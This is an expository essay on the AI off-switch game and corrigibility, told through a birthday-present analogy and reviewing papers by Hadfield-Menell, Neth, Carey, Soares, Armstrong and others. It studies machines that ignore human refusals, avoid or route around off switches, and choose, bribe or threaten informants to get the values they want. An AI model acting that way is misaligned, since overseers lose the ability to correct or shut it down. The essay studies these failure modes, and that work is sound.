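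For the helper, these options are buying the paint set outright, bringing nothing, and proposing the paint set. Suppose that proposing costs nothing, and that his friend accepts any present she would rather have than nothing and refuses any other. A refusal leaves her with no present, which is worth 0. A painter accepts and a runner refuses, so the proposal is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

This compares with 3.6 for buying the paint set outright and 4 for the voucher.

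Proposing a present is never worse than buying it outright or bringing nothing, as long as she decides correctly. Let U be the value of the present to her, with no present at 0. If the helper decides alone, he buys it when E[U] is positive and otherwise brings nothing, so he gets max(E[U], 0). If he proposes it, she accepts when U is positive and refuses when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0) whatever U turns out to be. This is never less than U, so its expectation is at least E[U]. It is also never less than 0, so its expectation is at least 0. Therefore

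E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is strictly greater if he gives some credence both to her wanting the present and to her not wanting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as their main theorem. It holds even if he is 99 per cent sure that she paints, although his gain from proposing is then only 0.06 and would disappear if he were certain.

With the original credences, proposing the paint set is worth 2.4 points more than buying it outright. This is the 0.4 chance that buying it would be a mistake, multiplied by the 6 points he would lose. It is also the value of the information in her refusal, because he learns from it that she doesn't want the paint set while he can still leave it in the shop. The inequality is therefore closely related to Good's theorem that free information cannot lower expected value.

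The gain depends on her refusing for a reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a robot switched off by a person with one switched off by a random event, such as lightning. If a coin toss decided whether the helper could buy the paint set, proposing it would be worth only half of 3.6, and he would do better to avoid the toss.

The theorem compares proposing a present only with buying that present or bringing nothing, so it doesn't show that a proposal beats every other present. Proposing the running shoes, for example, is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, no more than the voucher. The game also ends when she refuses. If he could then go back for the voucher, proposing the paint set would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and if he could buy the shoes it would be worth 10, as much as asking her what she likes. In the game as it stands, proposing is a poor substitute for asking a friend who can say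 what she wants. It is more useful with a friend who can't, since people who can't describe the present they would like can often tell immediately when they don't want the one proposed.

A proposal spoils the surprise just as a question does. If this takes 2 points off any present she accepts, the proposal is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, still better than the voucher. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a penalty for every message between the person and the robot. They conclude that people who want to keep a working off switch should not penalise the robot for communicating.

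### A friend who can be wrong

So far the friend has always made the right decision. But a runner may accept the paint set out of politeness, and a painter may refuse it because she thinks he shouldn't spend so much. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever hobby she has. The proposal is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−6) × e = 6 − 8.4e

This falls below the voucher's 4 once e exceeds about 0.24, and below the 3.6 for buying the paint set outright once e exceeds about 0.29. Beyond 0.29, her refusals are so unreliable that the paint set has a positive expected value even after she refuses it. If she is wrong 35 per cent of the time, for example, a refusal only lowers his credence that she paints to about 0.45, and the paint set is still worth about 1.1.

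Accepting out of politeness does less harm than refusing out of modesty. If the only mistake is that runners sometimes accept, the proposal is worth 6 − 2.4e. This never falls below 3.6, the value of buying the paint set outright, because at worst she accepts everything. If the only mistake is that painters sometimes refuse, the proposal is worth 6 − 6e, which is less than buying outright once e is above 0.4. The opposite is true for a present he would not otherwise have bought, because a mistaken refusal leaves her no worse off than if he had kept quiet, while a polite acceptance can harm her.

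*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general version of this calculation, with separate error rates for good and bad proposals. It represents a fallible person as a rational one whose utility function is sometimes reversed. Benavoli and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since people who make mistakes are not trying to do as badly as possible. But when someone can only accept or refuse, a mistake has the same result as deliberately choosing the worse option, so the expected values are still correct.

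Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already considered fallible people. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler could hardly judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

For people who make fewer mistakes than toddlers, they use a version of the noisy-choice model. With β as before measuring how reliably someone chooses, the probability that she accepts is

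1 / (1 + exp(−β × U))

If β is 1, a painter almost never refuses the paint set, which is worth 10 to her, and proposing it is worth about 5.99. If β is 0.1, a painter refuses it about 27 per cent of the time and a runner accepts it about 35 per cent of the time. The proposal is then worth about 3.5, slightly less than buying the paint set outright.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a helper whose credences about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of proposing over the better of buying and bringing nothing is

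σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here C is the probability that she overrules what he would have done on his own, and S is the average rate at which her probability of accepting rises with U. The term |μ| × C is what he would lose if she overruled him at random. The term σ² × S is what he gains because her decisions follow her wants. He should therefore propose when he is very unsure and she is fairly reliable. If he is confident and she is unreliable, he should buy the present when μ is positive and bring nothing when it is negative.

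Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy indication of what each customer wants. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, which suggests that designers should not simply make robots as uncertain as possible. Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty made it defer more but help less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Similarly, a helper who pretended to know nothing about his friend would readily let her refuse a present, but he would be as likely to propose a harpsichord as a paint set.

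### The hotel booking

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the theorem depends on strong assumptions that real machines may not meet. In the main example, adapted from one of Russell's, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always decides correctly, she will accept with a probability of 90 per cent, and the bookings she accepts are worth 45 on average. Proposing the hotel is then worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should ask.

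Now suppose that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she wants with probability e. Proposing is then worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−5) × e = 40.5 − 41e

If e is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking. For the helper with the paint set, buying outright becomes better only when the error rate reaches almost 29 per cent. Rob's threshold is lower because it is already confident, so it has only 0.5 to gain from a correct refusal and far more to lose from a mistaken one. For any error rate above zero, Rob would stop asking once it was confident enough.

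Alice's answers could mislead Rob because of a bad phone line, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Neth points out that a robot built to trust every answer would understand people poorly and do badly at many real tasks. Benavoli and colleagues are more optimistic about honesty. In their version of the game, the person first tells the robot her preferences, such as how much butter she likes in a risotto. They find that she has no reason to deceive a robot that is trying to serve her, although they allow for exceptions if she makes random errors. But a runner who claims to love her paint set wants to spare the helper's feelings, which the model leaves out.

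Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Rob therefore loses nothing by listening to Alice, as Good's theorem implies.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value, and Neth notes that agents with other attitudes to risk sometimes prefer not to learn. Suppose the helper follows Buchak's theory and squares his probabilities, and that he is 85 per cent sure his friend paints. The paint set scores about 5.6, so he would buy it. Her sister offers him a hint that is right 65 per cent of the time. If she said "runner", he would be only about 75 per cent sure that his friend paints, and he would switch to the voucher because he needs to be about 79 per cent sure to risk the paint set. Before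 he hears the hint, the plan of listening and then choosing scores only about 4.8, because the hint could easily put him off a present his friend would love. He would therefore rather not hear it. Designers could avoid building machines that reason this way, but many people are cautious about risk and may want a machine that acts for them to be cautious too.

The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will revise its credences by Bayes' rule, and Neth doubts that a sensible machine would be certain of this. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, and any physical system can malfunction. If a machine gives any credence to revising its beliefs wrongly, there is some situation where it does better to refuse free information.

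These two assumptions about the agent seem to matter less when the recipient is reliable and her refusal is final. Whether she paints or runs, proposing is then at least as good as buying outright, so a cautious helper will prefer it too. With squared probabilities and the original credence of 0.6, proposing the paint set scores 0.6² × 10 = 3.6, while buying it outright scores −0.24. He also cannot misinterpret her answer if he has no further decision to make. The assumptions matter more when a machine hears what someone wants and then decides whether to comply.

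Neth accepts that Rob is rational not to ask Alice if her answers are unreliable, and that this is fine if Rob's initial credences are reasonable. But designers wanted to make the machine uncertain because nobody knows how to write down the right objective for it. If it defers only when its initial credences are right, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that was confident people would approve, and slightly distrusted their answers, might carry out the plan without asking.

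This critique limits where the theorem applies but does not refute it. The theorem assumes a person who always decides correctly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves showed that deference can fail when she doesn't. Neth shows that when the machine is confident, even a small error rate is enough to make deference fail, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee. The stronger the assumptions a proof needs, the fewer real machines it covers. The helper with the paint set doesn't need a guarantee, and he should propose the set as long as his friend decides wrongly less than about 24 per cent of the time.

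### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the robot knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, but a real helper often does. For example, he may have noticed that the paints in the box are dried out, while only his friend knows whether she paints.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study cases like this. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant can see whether the code it has written is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

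| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. If she answers as before, the average rises to 1.75. This plan is better because legacy code can do little harm, and if the assistant asked about it, she would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works well. So even with a perfectly rational person whose aims it shares, the assistant does better if it sometimes acts without her permission.

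Under this plan, a question also gives her information, because the assistant asks only when the code is modern. Similarly, if a helper buys good paint sets without asking and asks only about doubtful ones, a friend who knows this can take the question as a warning.

Garber and colleagues prove that the helper can always defer without loss if his knowledge adds nothing to the recipient's, and that he never needs to defer if hers adds nothing to his. Both results hold even when neither of them knows everything. Their work therefore extends the original theorem as well as limiting where it applies.

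One might expect a helper to defer more as the recipient learns more. This is not always so. In a variant of the file example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She then says yes only on version 2.0, and the average value is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She says no on version 1.0 and yes on the other two, and the average rises to about 1.33. She can now prevent the worst outcome without blocking code B on version 1.1. The assistant does better not to ask about code A, because the same answers would be wrong for it on versions 1.0 and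 1.1.

Giving the helper less information can also make it defer less. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should leave the decision to her unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it should leave the decision to her only when there are few.

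Communication can have the same effect. It never lowers the value of the best joint plan, and the assistant can always defer if it can tell her everything it has seen, and never needs to if she can tell it everything she knows. Between these extremes, being able to say a little more can make it defer less. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives an example in which the assistant sees one of three signals. If it can't send messages, it should always defer. If it can send one of two messages, it can use them to tell her which of two rare signals it has seen, and act alone when it sees the common one. The rare signals can be made arbitrarily rare, so it may hardly ever defer. With the paper's payoffs, another plan that always defers does equally well, but a small increase in one payoff makes acting alone on the common signal better. With three messages, the assistant can always defer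 again.

These plans are the best ones by the numbers in the tables, but Garber and colleagues still worry that they involve less deference, because the numbers may not capture everything the person wants. She may care about being consulted, for instance, or the designers may have left out some harm that she would have noticed. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts a single round, and they don't know how often cases like their examples arise in practice. A helper in a shop usually has an easier task, because he can tell his friend everything he knows about the paint set in a sentence or two, including that the paints have dried out, and then let her decide.

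## When the helper is too sure or has the wrong possibilities in mind

A helper who is unsure what his friend wants has reasons to play safe, to ask her and to let her refuse, but all of these reasons weaken as he becomes more confident. Under the choice model used earlier, if he saw her pick the exhibition over the race on four or five separate occasions, he would be about 99 per cent sure that she paints. The table below shows how this confidence affects his decisions.

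The last column assumes that the only alternative to the paint set is no present, as in the off-switch game.

| Credence that she paints | Best choice without asking | Its expected value | Value of a truthful answer | Error rate above which he should ignore her refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Voucher | 4 | 6 | 29% |
| 0.8 | Paint set | 6.8 | 3.2 | 13% |
| 0.9 | Paint set | 8.4 | 1.6 | 6% |
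| 0.99 | Paint set | 9.84 | 0.16 | 0.6% |

At 0.99, a truthful answer would add only 0.16, so he won't ask if asking itself subtracts 0.5. Letting her refuse is worth 9.9 − 9.96e, where e is again the probability that she decides wrongly, which is less than 9.84 when e is above about 0.6 per cent. A friend who makes one wrong decision in a hundred is a very good judge of presents, but by this calculation he should still overrule her. If he could go back for the voucher after a refusal, the threshold would rise only to about 1.7 per cent.

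He may also give up her chance to correct him later. At a credence of 0.6, engraving the paint box was a bad mistake, because he gave up the exchange for one extra point. Engraving becomes the better choice at about 0.93. At 0.99, the engraved set is worth 10.83 and the set with a gift receipt 9.97, so he has her name engraved on the box.

### Nothing left to learn

Suppose his friend offers to take the money and choose her own present. She doesn't know the shops as well as he does and would buy something worth 7. With his probability at 0.6, his best choice is worth 4, so he should hand over the money. After he sees her at one exhibition, his best choice is worth nearly 7, so he should still hand over the money. After a second exhibition, his best choice is worth about 8.7, so he should keep the money.

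He may have a reason to keep the money from the start. If he expects to learn what she likes before her birthday, his best plan is to turn down her offer now, watch her for a few weeks and then buy a present worth nearly 10.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument about machines. Its example is a machine that gives equal credence to three utility functions, U(1), U(2) and U(3), and believes that people know which is right. It begins to act on U(1) and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that U(1) is wrong, which leaves the other two at even odds. It will prefer to let them switch it off if

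½U(2)(m) + ½U(3)(m) < ½U(2)(h₂) + ½U(3)(h₃)

Here m is the outcome if the machine maximises the average of the two functions, and h₂ and h₃ are what people would achieve without it if U(2) or U(3) is right. The inequality can hold even if people are much less capable than the machine, because they would pursue the right goal. It fails if the machine has a good enough hedge, just as the helper would keep the money if the voucher were worth 8.

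But the machine could also avoid the off switch, learn which function is right and then maximise that one. If it is more capable than people, this is better than letting them switch it off. It could even foresee what it would eventually learn. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post on LessWrong, it might then act on that result immediately and ignore people frantically trying to tell it that they had made a mistake.

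If we tried to prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't learn which function is right by watching people, it would have no reason to defer to them. It defers only because it thinks people act on the right function, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence of which function is right. If it could learn nothing from their behaviour, it would follow the average, as with the coin in the sealed box.

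Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already made the argument briefly in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a machine *corrigible* if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. They imagine a machine that aims to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. Its programmers assume they can stop it from doing anything alarming by telling it they are dissatisfied. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them.

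A machine would apparently keep deferring only if it believed that its conclusions would be wrong even after it had allowed for that belief, and that only shutting down was safe. Arbital compares this to the puzzle of Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he picks. Decision theories differ on how to handle the puzzle, and it isn't clear that any of them offers reasoning a machine could use.

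### If the helper is right

The best reply is that a helper with a sound model of what his friend wants should overrule her, because that is what she would want. A good parent doesn't move out when a furious toddler shouts that she wants to live alone. The parent understands the toddler's wishes better than she expresses them by shouting, so obeying her would not respect them.

Suppose 10,000 people have given the helper exactly the same evidence as his friend, and he is right to be 99 per cent sure that each of them paints, so that 9,900 paint and 100 run. If each decides wrongly 2 per cent of the time, 198 painters refuse the paint set by mistake and 98 runners refuse it correctly. About two-thirds of the refusals are therefore mistakes. On average, these people would do better if they agreed in advance that he should ignore refusals.

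Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. The post describes a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It would ask people for their favourite colour and then make the paperclips. Russell objected that this could happen only if its designers had given every other possible want a probability of zero. He said a properly designed machine would start with a broad range of possibilities and, while it still had something to learn, would act cautiously, ask permission and observe. He added that if it ended up serving a utility function that was wrong by only 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve by themselves.

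Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the trouble, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks that for any learning rule people now know how to write down, the machine's average utility function at that point would be far from what people want.

The post concludes that the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes the same view. It accepts the case for deference if a machine has well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people, but warns that the case weakens if either is missing.

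That seems right. Both sides can accept the arithmetic and still disagree about how wrong a learner's model is likely to be. Russell's 0.1 per cent fairly describes some errors. If the helper misjudges how reliably his friend chooses her outings, for example, he will usually still buy the right present. But leaving out a possibility can do a lot of harm even if the rest of the model is accurate.

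### "Please, nothing"

Suppose the friend has just cleared out her flat and wants no present. The paint set and the shoes are each worth −6 to her. The voucher is worth −2, because she would feel obliged to use it. The helper has never considered that she might want no present, so his credence in that possibility is zero.

She tells him, "Please, nothing." He thinks painters and runners each say this out of politeness one time in ten, so his credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 and he buys the voucher. He would do the same if she repeated it every day for a year, because he gives zero credence to her wanting no present, and Bayes' rule only multiplies credences, so that credence stays at zero.

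If he had started with a credence of 1 per cent that she wanted nothing, and thought that someone who wanted nothing would say so nine times in ten, her first request would have raised that credence to about 8 per cent. Provided each request was separate evidence, a second would have raised it to 45 per cent and a third to 88 per cent. The voucher has a negative expected value once the credence is above two-thirds, so he would bring nothing after the third request.

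Watching her doesn't help either. Suppose she has no preference between exhibitions and races and tosses a coin every Saturday. The longer the helper watches, the surer he tends to become of a preference she doesn't have. After 100 Saturdays, there is about a six in ten chance that he will be more than 99 per cent sure of one particular hobby, because one kind of outing will usually be several ahead and in his model each extra one multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

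The helper's own choices can also keep him from noticing his mistake, as when a polite thank-you leads him to buy the same present every year. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses a similar problem for an agent that can be either honest or sycophantic. An agent with a correct model of the consequences settles on whichever action the true probabilities favour, but one with a misspecified model can settle on either action under the same conditions.

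### A robot with a missing feature

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how such faults affect a robot that takes orders. In each round, a person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action depends on its features, each multiplied by a weight that only the person knows. The robot estimates these weights from the person's orders.

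With a correct model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better whenever the person makes mistakes that it can learn to correct. The worse her orders are, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, but the robot also takes longer to learn from them.

Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong list of features. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right list, and they still learned to do as well as possible. Robots with too few features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had just followed orders. Similarly, a helper who doesn't know that his friend's flat is tiny may think she is being modest when she asks for the smaller easel.

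They also proved that a robot of this kind will never follow an order that is best under none of the sets of wants it considers. "Please, nothing" is such an order, because the voucher is worth more than no present in both columns of the birthday table. No credences in those columns could therefore lead the helper to bring nothing.

Being wrong about how reliably the person chooses did less damage, at least for one simple method. A robot that uses the weights that best explain the person's orders acts the same way whatever reliability it assumes, because changing the assumption only multiplies all the weights by the same factor. The theoretically optimal robot also uses its starting credences, and it can go wrong if it assumes the wrong reliability. Milli and colleagues conclude that a simpler method may be safer than the optimal one when the model could be faulty.

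They also tested a way for a robot to notice that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether its simple method would have chosen the same action given only that order. If the robot has the right features, the method's choice should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, the robot assumes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. Robots with missing features did better with this test, and robots with a complete list did as well as before.

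### A sign error

The test doesn't catch every fault. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot that can't tell a better action from a worse one. It records both as the same action, and whenever it decides to take that action, it does the worse one. During the trial period, the person repeatedly orders the better action, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. It passes the test and then performs the worse action indefinitely. A helper who can't tell watercolours from oils could pass a similar test. Each time his friend asks for watercolours, he notes that she wants paints, and once he is confident, he buys her oils.

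Carey's main example is a game built on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the original name for the assistance game. The person is equally likely to be either of two types. A modest action is worth 1 to both types, while a risky one is worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second. The person tells the robot which action to take. There is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate the risky action's value to the second type as 54 instead of −50.

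The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth at least 2 to everyone, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and the person is of the second type. Losing 50 in those games lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average whatever she does.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects more from carrying on than from stopping. If the designers force the robot to stop when told, she can order the modest action and use the switch if the robot starts the risky one. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

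This fails again if the robot can take a route on which the person cannot use the switch. Carey considers two ways to discourage the robot from taking it. One is a large reward for shutting down, but that makes the working robot shut down too, so the person gets nothing. The other is to make the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would have expected from continuing from that point. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's total reward, but not if it slightly raises it. The engraved paint box is similar, because one extra point is enough to make a confident helper give up the exchange.

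The sign error is artificial, and Carey chose the numbers so that one rare fault would outweigh everything else. But the example shows that the off-switch theorem gives no protection against a fault in the robot's own payoffs. The theorem assumes that everything else is working correctly, so it leaves out the cases for which designers mainly want an off switch.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to consider more possibilities. A 1 per cent credence that the friend wanted nothing was enough for her to convince the helper of it, and in the experiments by Milli and colleagues extra features did far less harm than missing ones. But someone has to think of the possibilities first. Carey notes that reasoning over every possible world and every possible utility function is computationally intractable, so designers will have to use shortcuts, which may contain mistakes of their own.

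The helper could add a column called "something else", but to fill it with numbers he would have to decide how someone with unknown wants would behave. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book, says that Russell would let the machine add features it did not start with, though the reviewer doesn't see how. The reviewer worries more that this approach needs many components to each be nearly right. The reviewer prefers a machine that does whatever a person would rate most highly after thinking at length, because errors in predicting her ratings seem less likely to make the machine work against her. That might make some failures milder, but a helper who takes "Please, nothing" for politeness would still predict a high rating for the voucher.

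A second remedy is to check whether any of the possibilities fits. The helper has to do this separately, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. The check would work well for the friend who tosses a coin every Saturday. The helper's model predicts that a painter will choose about 73 exhibitions out of 100 and a runner about 27. If she chooses 50, neither prediction is close, since a painter would choose 50 or fewer less than once in a million times. He should then stop relying on the table and ask her an open question, or do as she says. The check is less useful for a single present, because he may have only two or three observations, and nearly any possibility would fit those.

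The third remedy is a right of refusal that doesn't depend on the helper's estimate. If his friend says no, he leaves the present in the shop, however sure he is that she would love it. This rule lowers the expected value by about 0.44 points if his table is right, he is 99 per cent sure that she paints, and she decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time. It raises the expected value by 5.7 points if she wants nothing and would refuse the paint set 95 per cent of the time. The rule is therefore worth having if the chance that she wants nothing is more than about 7 per cent. If the overlooked possibility were a dangerous allergy, with the paint set worth −100, a chance of one in 200 would be enough.

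The helper can't do this calculation from his own table, because it puts the chance at zero. Someone else has to make the rule for him, and it must be hard to evade. For example, a rule that he must put back whatever she refuses in the shop won't bind him if he shops without her. Soares and colleagues compare penalties for this kind of evasion to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They doubt the penalties would be enough, because a machine that has an incentive to avoid correction will look for ways that the penalties don't cover.

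Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for its designers to verify rigorously, that can override the rest of the machine. The machine should have no reason to remove the module and some slight reason to keep it, even if its beliefs and goals are badly wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe one. A gift receipt is fairly similar to such a system, since the shop will honour it however badly the helper has misjudged his friend, although engraving the box cancels it.

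### The present that looks best

A helper who has considered the right possibilities can still be too optimistic if he estimates the value of many presents and buys the one with the highest estimate. Some of his estimates will be too high and others too low, and the highest is likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

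More options make the disappointment larger. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about 2 standard deviations for thirty options. If a shop has thirty presents that are each worth 4 to the friend, and the helper's estimates have a standard deviation of 3, the best-looking present will seem worth about 10. When Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulation results, they confirmed that the disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best.

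Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the helper believed about presents of that kind before he looked at this one. Suppose he knows that presents from this shop are worth 4 to her on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If both the true values and his errors follow bell curves, an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 3 should get a weight of

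2² / (2² + 3²) = 4/13 ≈ 0.31

A gadget that looks worth 10 is then worth about 4 + 0.31 × 6 = 5.8 on average. If all his estimates are equally unreliable, this correction lowers the high ones and raises the low ones without changing their order. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, makes the related point that the curse is overestimating the result and doesn't mean the decision was bad.

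But the correction can change the decision if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the helper thinks a paint set is worth 9, and he knows enough about paint sets that his error has a standard deviation of only 1. This estimate gets a weight of 0.8, so its corrected value is 8. He should buy the paint set instead of the gadget, although the gadget looked better at first.

If the credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are accurate, the expected values in the birthday table don't need this correction, because they already take the helper's prior into account. For rougher estimates, the correction is only as good as the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction loses its guarantee if the prior differs from the true distribution. If the helper believes the shop's presents are worth 8 to his friend on average, but they are really worth 4, his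 corrected value for the gadget is 8.6, and she will probably still be disappointed.

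## When wants can be changed or were never settled

A helper can influence what his friend says she wants, and sometimes what she does want. She may also have no settled wants for him to discover. So far we have ignored both possibilities and assumed that she has definite wants, which he may guess badly but cannot change.

### Cake or death

A truthful answer from the friend is worth 6, so asking her seemed an easy decision. But an agent can be built that learns what to value and still has a reason not to ask. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses a puzzle that Armstrong had posed in an online post, *Cake, or death!*

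An agent considers two utility functions equally likely to be right. Under one, it scores a point for every cake it bakes, and under the other, a point for every death it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask its programmer which function is right without losing any points, and it will accept the answer completely. If it doesn't ask, the expected score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the cake and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for the deaths, so it kills three people.

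The naive formula for the value of an action a is

Σₖ P(w(k) | a) × Σᵢ P(u(i) is right | a) × u(i)(w(k))

Each w(k) is a possible outcome, and the last term is its value under u(i). The mistake is in the middle term, which is the agent's credence before it hears the answer. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If he says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from causing three deaths without asking, so the agent doesn't ask.

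A helper who used this formula wouldn't ask his friend what she likes. If he asked, he would expect to end up with the paint set 60 per cent of the time and the shoes 40 per cent. By his present credences these are worth 3.6 and 0.4, for an average of 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.32. The voucher is worth 4, so he would buy that instead.

The repair replaces P(u(i) is right | a) with P(u(i) is right | w(k)), so the agent judges each outcome by what it would believe in that outcome. If the programmer says "cake", the cake counts as 1, and if he says "death", the deaths count as 3. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. For the birthday present, the repaired formula gives the usual value of 10. Armstrong thinks the mistake is obvious in an example this small but easy to make without noticing.

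### When the agent knows what the answer will be

The repaired agent can still go wrong. Suppose it works out that its programmer would say "cake", but its credences will stay at 50–50 until it hears him say so. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, which it still values at 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would give something up for the chance to ask.

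The helper has the same problem only if one kind of recipient is easier to please than the other. Suppose the shop has sold out of running shoes, so the best gift for a runner is the voucher. He is 80 per cent sure that his friend paints, which makes the paint set worth 6.8. His friend's sister then tells him that, if asked, his friend would truthfully say that she runs. If his credences can change only in response to his friend's own words, the paint set still seems worth 6.8 to him. Asking would leave him with a voucher worth 4, so he avoids the question and buys the paint set.

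A sensible helper would have changed his mind as soon as he heard from the sister. Armstrong turns this into a condition on the agent's credences. For every action a and every utility function u,

E[P(u is right) | a] = P(u is right)

The agent's credence may change a lot, but the agent can't expect any of its actions to move that credence in a particular direction. A helper who starts at 0.6 and asks an honest question will end up at 1 or 0, so his expected credence after asking is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If he already knows the answer, his credence must already match it.

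This isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it doesn't ask about values, it expects to make three of the easier thing, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will hear that the harder thing is the right one to make, so it will make one of that, worth 1. It therefore prefers not to ask, even though its credence in "cake" is 0.5 on average either way. To prevent this, Armstrong requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are easy. He says it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, or whether it is too strong to be useful.

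A commenter on *Cake, or death!* suggests the simpler solution of defining a possible world by what would happen under each action the agent might take. A world in which the programmer would say "cake" if asked is then the same world whether or not the agent asks him, so the agent gains nothing by keeping quiet.

### Choosing whom to ask

In one variant of the puzzle, the agent can choose whom to ask. A hundred people called Harry would say "cake", and one called Gertrude would say "death". If the agent treats whatever answer it hears as settling the matter, then with the earlier numbers asking a Harry is worth 1, asking nobody is worth 1.5 and asking Gertrude is worth 3, so it asks Gertrude. The agent also creates the next thousand people and can decide how many are Harrys and how many are Gertrudes. This makes it hard to fix the problem by telling the agent to follow the majority, because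 it could create a majority that would say "death".

The helper has similar opportunities. His friend's mother still thinks of her as a painter and would say so whether or not it was true, while her running partner would always say that she runs. With the shoes sold out, a helper who believed whatever he was told would ask the mother. Her answer would lead him to a present he would score at 10, and the running partner's would lead him to one he would score at 4.

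Armstrong lists many ways an agent could influence the answer even when it has only one person to ask. It could ask when the person is tired, use ambiguous words, or choose a hypothetical case that tends to produce a favorable reply. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten the person, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

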